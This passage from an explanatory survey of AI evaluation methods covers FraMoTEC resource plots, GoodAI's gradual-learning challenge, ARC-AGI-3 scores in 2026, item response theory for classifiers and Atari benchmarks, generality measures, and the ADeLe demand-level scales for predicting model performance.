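Every task takes time and energy. Thorarensen and colleagues thought intelligence exists only because these resources are limited, since with unlimited time a system could solve anything by chance. For a given task, FraMoTEC can plot the least energy needed to finish in each possible time and add the controller's attempts to the same graph. A controller that takes 30 seconds and 700 joules is clearly better at a task than one that takes two minutes and 20,000 joules. But if the slower one spent the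 extra effort learning about its surroundings, it may do better on the next task.

They demonstrated the kit with a simple reinforcement learner using an algorithm called SARSA, which learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each state. It could run a 200-watt motor forwards or backwards at full power, or leave it off. It first practised from starting positions close to the goal, then from progressively further away, and finally got 200 tries at the real task, still learning as it went. In the one-dimensional race it had 60 seconds and 5,000 joules, enough for only 25 seconds at full power. The harder task added a plotter that the learner had to switch on at the right position. The learner could not move while the plotter was on, so if it switched the plotter on too early, it had to switch it off again before moving. This task had the same time limit but an energy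 limit of 10,000 joules.

Thorarensen and colleagues also wrote a controller by hand for the plotting task. It drove at full power towards the goal and switched on the plotter when it was close enough. It performed much better and more consistently than the learner, but it didn't improve over the 200 tries. This illustrates the case against one-off tests, because the controller that could not learn would have scored higher on a single test.

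In the last demonstration, a different hand-written controller had to bring first 10 and then 20 values to a target, with 100 runs of each task. It always worked on the value furthest from its target. The larger task took more time and energy, but less than twice as much. Thorarensen and colleagues concluded that the controller scaled well, though they noted that the result might also reflect how they had built the environment.

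These demonstrations show that the kit works and that its graphs can distinguish skill from improvement. They are too small to show whether performance on such tasks predicts anything about a more capable system. They also did not measure transfer as Bieger and colleagues had defined it, because the learner practised on easier versions of each task but was not compared with one that had started on the full version. The kit also lacked most of the theory. Thorarensen and colleagues still wanted to be able to predict how an extra goal or dimension would change the minimum time and energy.

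### The General AI Challenge

A Prague company, GoodAI, tried to test transfer on a larger scale with an open competition. As its founder Rosa (2017) announced in *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, GoodAI planned to award $5 million over several years, including $50,000 for a six-month warm-up round that began on 15 February 2017. The subject of the round was gradual learning, the use of existing skills to learn new ones more efficiently. In the notation of Bieger and colleagues, an agent that has trained on X should satisfy

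T(Y, A, K₁; p) < T(Y, A, K₀; p)

so that it learns Y faster than a copy of itself that never trained on X. The call for EGPAI (2017) listed catastrophic forgetting among the challenge's main obstacles, which suggests a further condition:

P(X, A, K₂) ≥ P(X, A, K₁)

Here K₂ is the agent's knowledge after training on X and then on Y. The condition is that learning Y must not make the agent worse at X.

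GoodAI based its public training tasks on a set proposed in *CommAI*. At each step, the environment sent the agent one byte of data and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and the agent sent one byte back. The agent received no signal when one task ended and the next began, and it could not ask to repeat an earlier task. The first tasks were very small, and each taught a skill that later ones required.

A programmer could have solved the public tasks by writing the necessary rules into the agent. According to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, its staff therefore tested the agents on a secret curriculum, a modified and extended version of the public one. They also added a "scrambler" to encourage general solutions. GoodAI later considered using it in tests on people too, to remove many human biases from the tasks, which suggests that the scrambler disguised familiar symbols. The main prize was for the agent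 that solved every task in the fewest steps. A jury would award a separate prize for the most promising idea.

GoodAI also looked for a way to measure the complexity of its tasks independently of any particular agent. It proposed building the smallest model that predicts a task's responses as well as possible, then calculating how much information about the past that model has to store. If the models of two tasks had much in common, an agent might be able to reuse what it had learned. The method could have supplied part of the missing task theory, but GoodAI had only preliminary results for some of the tasks when it wrote up the idea in August 2017.

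GoodAI was due to speak at the Melbourne workshop, but no surviving record shows that it presented its August paper there. The workshop took place five days after the evaluation began and nearly six weeks before the results came out, so participants could discuss the evaluation only as work in progress.

Rosa (2017) reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered for the round. GoodAI received 13 submissions, eight of which included an agent. The best agent completed nearly 25% of the tasks in the secret curriculum. GoodAI did not award the main prize. The jury also chose no winner for the best idea, but split $7,000 between four finalists.

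These results are weaker evidence about gradual learning than one might expect. Some submissions used their whole 24 hours of computing time on the first task, so they never reached the point where earlier skills could have helped. GoodAI also found that handling 256 possible symbols caused needless technical trouble, and that some early tasks switched to the next one sooner than contestants would have liked. Under the scoring rule, an agent that learned each task quickly from scratch could have won without reusing anything, unless the examiners also compared it with a fresh copy. The jury had results from additional tests for gradual learning, which helped with this problem, but the main prize depended only on finishing the tasks quickly.

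GoodAI kept the unsolved tasks secret because it planned to reuse them in 2018. GoodAI's *Round results* does not list that second attempt. The only other round listed there is a competition for proposals on avoiding a race to build general AI.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

Today's language models have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so testing how they learn requires tasks they haven't seen before. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March 2026, uses abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to discover the rules, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The benchmark has no known link to EGPAI, but it tests much the same ability.

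The scores depend partly on how many actions a player uses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes setting the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, whom the organisers had not selected for skill at puzzles. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which is somewhat stricter than a typical person's performance because it leaves out those who failed. Counting actions also prevents a program from getting a high score by trying everything until something works.

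In the spring of 2026, the best models could hardly play these games. The blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, gave scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The top score then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100%.

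Some of the improvement depends on how the test lets a model remember. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative uses the developer's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long histories. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the alternative. The leaderboard's figure for GPT-6 matches the higher result, so the November scores probably also come from the alternative set-up.

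Developers had already argued about this in the summer, when OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol could match Opus 5 if ARC Prize used different settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the benchmark's creator, François Chollet, accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer but ruled out software built for the benchmark. Accepting those settings seems reasonable, since anyone using the model would have the same memory features, but the score then reflects both the model and its memory system.

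With those features, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. It also kept compact notes on each game's rules, the positions of objects and its planned moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is fairly close to what Bieger and colleagues meant by predicting a phenomenon, achieving goals with it and recreating it, although ARC Prize scored only the gameplay.

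Energy was one of the two resources counted in FraMoTEC, and people still use far less of it than AI systems do. ARC Prize estimated that the energy a human brain uses per game attempted would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public, so even if the run covered all 110 non-public games, it cost more than $170 per game. That price covers more than electricity, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

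ARC Prize does not regard the results as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The scores also leave out much of what Bieger and colleagues wanted to measure. In the standard set-up, a model keeps its notes for only one game, so the score measures how efficiently it learned that game, but not whether it would then learn a related game faster or still play the first one well. An examiner could test both by letting a model keep its notes across two related games, comparing its performance on the second with that of a copy that had not played the first, and then having it play the first again.

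## Inferring abilities from benchmark results

Even well-chosen test tasks produce only a table of results, which researchers usually reduce to an average. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) pointed out that predicting from this average gives the model the same chance of solving a very easy problem as a very hard one. The average also poorly predicts the model's results on other mathematics tests. Two systems can both score 50%, one by solving the easier half of the problems and the other by solving a random half.

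Psychologists had faced a similar problem with people. According to Hernández-Orallo's survey *AI Evaluation* (2014), they took several decades to establish the distinction between general abilities and specific knowledge or skills. The EGPAI organisers suggested adapting three psychometric tools to AI in both their 2016 call for papers (aconf, *Call for paper*) and their 2017 one (EasyChair): item response theory (IRT); adaptive testing, in which each question depends on the answers so far; and hierarchical factor analysis, which is used to find a few underlying abilities that explain why some scores rise and fall together.

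### Item response theory

IRT treats ability as a hidden quantity and infers it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its two-parameter model is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a test taker gets an item (a single question or task) right. The test taker's ability is θ (theta), and b is the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, so someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around that point, and exp is the exponential function.

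If the discrimination is 2, a test taker of ability 1 has a 0.88 chance of success on an item of difficulty 0 and a 0.12 chance on one of difficulty 2. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 0.62 and 0.38, so the result would be much weaker evidence of the test taker's ability. If the discrimination were negative, weaker test takers would do better than stronger ones.

A three-parameter version adds the chance of guessing correctly, which should be about 0.25 on a multiple-choice question with four options. This would raise the 0.12 above to 0.34.

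The abilities and the item parameters are both unknown at the start. A common solution, Birnbaum's method, begins with a rough estimate of each ability, such as the number of correct answers. It then finds the item parameters that best fit the results, uses them to re-estimate the abilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. This method estimates difficulty entirely from the results, unlike Hernández-Orallo's theoretical measure, which is the complexity of a task's simplest solution.

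In the two-parameter model, if everyone answers the same items, a test taker's estimated ability depends on the total discrimination of the items they got right, not on how hard those items were. Suppose a test has three items with discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5. Someone who solves only the first gets a higher estimate than someone who solves only the other two, because 2 is more than 1.5.

### Classifiers and noisy data

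*Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* applied the three-parameter model to classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues presented the paper at the main ECAI conference in 2016. The test takers were 128 classifiers from 15 families, including decision trees and neural networks, and each example in a dataset was an item.

One dataset was artificial, with 200 points in three classes and 10% random noise added. The model gave negative discrimination to exactly the 20 noisy points. A good classifier learns the real pattern and therefore disagrees with a wrong label, while a poor one may match it by accident. IRT can therefore help find errors in a test, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to language model benchmarks.

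The noise also lowered the ability estimate of a perfect classifier. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had added seven artificial classifiers, including one that was given the correct labels and so always succeeded. Many other classifiers received higher ability estimates, because the model counts success on an item with negative discrimination as evidence of low ability. When the researchers removed those items, the perfect classifier ranked first. They considered its earlier, lower ranking reasonable, since a perfect score on noisy data suggests cheating or memorisation.

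The guessing parameter did not have its usual meaning. A random classifier should get 36% of the artificial dataset right, but estimates of the parameter for individual points ranged from nearly 0 to 0.71. The researchers concluded that the parameter only gave the curves more freedom to fit the data.

They also plotted the accuracy of nine classifiers against difficulty for a set of heart disease records. A nearest-neighbour method, which labels a case from the most similar known cases, was the best on easy and medium records but second worst on the hardest sixth. Someone who could estimate the difficulty of a new case could use such curves to choose a classifier for it.

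### Atari and other video games

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) extended the method to programs that play games. Its reference list includes their earlier paper from EGPAI 2017, the Melbourne workshop, titled "AI results for the Atari 2600 games: difficulty and discrimination using IRT".

For the 2018 study, they collected published results for about 40 learning techniques on 49 Atari games and for 23 programs in the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, which uses games that the entrants haven't seen. Each program in the competition played 49 games, with five levels per game and five attempts per level, which made 28,175 trials across all the programs. The two-parameter model requires each result to be either a success or a failure, so they counted an Atari result as a success if it reached human level, and a competition result as a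 success if the program won at least as often as it lost.

An item provides no information for IRT if every system passes it or every system fails it. This ruled out eight Atari games, including Ms. Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, which no technique played at human level. Discrimination was positive for 37 of the other 41 games and for 148 of the 154 competition items analysed.

Tennis had the highest difficulty of any Atari game, 8.22, but a discrimination of −0.13. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggested that a weak player can avoid a heavy defeat by never serving, while winning takes fairly elaborate play. With these numbers, however, the formula gives an agent of average ability, 0 on this scale, a 74% chance of success. When discrimination is negative, the difficulty b is the ability above which agents are more likely to fail than succeed, so a high b doesn't mean that an item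 is hard.

Some other estimates were extreme, and difficulties in the competition ranged from −30 to 85. An item's difficulty is the point where its curve crosses 50%, and if the curve is nearly flat, that point can be far beyond the ability of any real agent. The researchers found no item whose model fitted badly enough to discard, but such extreme values are better read as a sign of a flat curve than as measurements of difficulty.

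### Generality

IRT describes an item with two numbers, difficulty and discrimination, but an agent with only one. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo added a second number for agents, generality, which measures whether an agent does consistently well on easy problems and fails only on hard ones. The journal version of the study, *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), illustrates the idea with calculators. An ordinary pocket calculator is general at multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display, while a calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general.

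They defined generality as:

γ = 1 / Σ σ_h²

Here σ_h² is the variance of the agent's scores on problems of difficulty h, and the sum runs over all levels of difficulty. Suppose two agents each attempt two problems at each of four levels:

| Difficulty level | Agent A's scores | Agent B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.0 | 1.0, 0.0 |
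| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Sum of variances** | **0.04** | **1.00** |
| **Generality** | **25** | **1** |

A's results depend mostly on difficulty. B solves one problem at every level and fails the other, so it probably has a speciality.

The formula measures only consistency. An agent that fails every problem, or scores exactly 0.5 on every problem, has no variance at any level, so its generality is infinite. Generality therefore makes sense only together with ability. In one of their comparisons, the researchers instead measured how steeply an agent's score falls as difficulty rises, which would rank both of these agents last.

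They found almost no correlation between ability and generality (−0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for the competition). They took this as reassuring evidence that progress on these benchmarks had not reduced generality. But with about 40 techniques in one sample and 23 in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Many of the Atari techniques were also variants of a single algorithm, deep Q-learning.

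### Who else took the test

An agent's estimated ability can change when other agents join the comparison, even if its own results stay the same. This matters more in AI, where new models appear every month, than in human testing, where the population changes slowly. Factor analysis has the same weakness. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cited an analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks that found three underlying abilities: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Zhou and colleagues noted that another analysis only months later found different abilities.

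Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggested estimating the item parameters once, using them to measure new agents, and re-estimating only when the population has changed significantly. They also suggested including some agents of roughly known ability, as an earlier study had done with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and tend to improve as the number of trees grows. They thought a measure of difficulty derived from the tasks themselves would be more principled.

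*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that item parameters estimated from tens or hundreds of models may be much less precise than those estimated from the large samples in human testing. It proposes getting more information from each answer by using the probability that a model assigns to each option, which some systems report. Assigning 99% to the right option is stronger evidence of ability than assigning it 51%, though right-or-wrong scoring counts both as correct. The framework can combine these probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong records.

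Researchers can also find more test takers by including small models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits IRT models to 568,900 answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions translated into several languages. The answers come from just over 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Questions that distinguish well between these small models may be far too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

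Once an examiner has good item parameters, a short test may be enough. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected an adaptive test to estimate a classifier's ability well with about a dozen items. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), which cites their work, develops adaptive tests for language models on tasks that are scored continuously instead of as right or wrong.

Deleting every item with negative discrimination is risky. A mislabelled question should be deleted, and so perhaps should a game that depends mostly on luck. But discrimination may also be negative because the strongest agents have specialised and neglected something easy, or because the item is the only one in the test that needs a particular skill. In the latter case, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggested adding more items like it, because deleting it would hide the gap.

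### Human abilities and machine abilities

Wang and colleagues, who included Hernández-Orallo, wanted evaluators to measure constructs, the abilities or traits that underlie performance but can't be observed directly. Evaluators would identify these constructs using theory or statistics, design items to measure them, and check that the results are consistent and predict something useful. They argue that a system with excellent communication and clinical reasoning should do well as a medical assistant, even in medical practices that don't exist yet. This conclusion is justified only if somebody has shown that measurements of these abilities predict performance in medicine.

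The same paper warns against giving human tests to machines without adapting them. Reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire should barely change a person's answers, but it can substantially change a language model's. Psychologists treat speed as a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models are usually faster than large ones without being more capable. Some constructs would need new definitions. For an AI system, emotional intelligence might mean recognising and responding to people's emotions, without the awareness of one's own emotions that the human definition includes.

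François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) supports standardised tests but recommends leaving out crystallised abilities, which draw on existing knowledge, and concentrating on those that help a system acquire new skills. That makes sense for measuring intelligence, but judging whether a system can answer a medical question also requires knowing how much medicine it has learned.

### General scales

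Zhou and colleagues tried to measure abilities without comparing systems. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of whoever answers it, from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, in a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the subject has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

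The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and reached consensus levels, and GPT-4o's agreement with those levels averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers called the collection the ADeLe battery, for "annotated demand levels", and tested 15 language models on it.

To measure an ability, they took the questions at each level of demand for it and kept only those that demanded no more than that level of anything else. They then fitted a curve like those of IRT to the model's success rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still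 be 4.3.

The ratings also showed that some benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended. A set of civil service examination questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Larger models knew more, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information. The step-by-step models also seemed better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions tested this.

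These scales solve the population problem by relying on the rubrics and on GPT-4o's reading of them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the levels. They based the abilities on a taxonomy meant for both humans and machines. This brings the work close to universal psychometrics, a topic in both EGPAI calls, but so far the people in the study have only rated questions, and nobody has used the battery to compare their abilities with those of the models.

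### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. For each model, they trained a random forest on the 18 demand levels plus a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared this forest with one that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a Llama model fine-tuned on the full text. The table gives the AUROC of each method, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

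| Questions | Demand levels | Word summary | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand levels ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama, but its probabilities were more accurate, with an average error of about 1 percentage point compared with 4. Training it took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor. On unfamiliar material, where users most need predictions, the demand-level predictor also ranked questions better.

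Reasoning models were the hardest to predict there. The AUROC for predicting OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues blamed a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly.

*Nature* published the study in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The 88% figure may be a misreading of the AUROC, because the 2025 version of the study gives AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.870 for these two models, on familiar tasks. If it is the share of correct predictions, the baseline is about 70%, the accuracy of predicting success every time on the battery.

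Other researchers have begun to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose smaller sets of test questions and save computing time. In the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author looks forward to adding scales for propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, and suggests they could help with safety evaluations.

Measuring stronger models will require harder questions. When fitting the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model would fail completely at level 20, and gave that assumed point half of the total weight. The estimated ability of a model that still answers most level 5 questions correctly therefore depends heavily on a level that nobody has tested. Zhou and colleagues proposed a second set of rubrics that would divide the top category into levels from 5 to 10 without changing the existing ratings.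 In 2026 the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, still offered only the first version and invited other researchers to contribute further levels.
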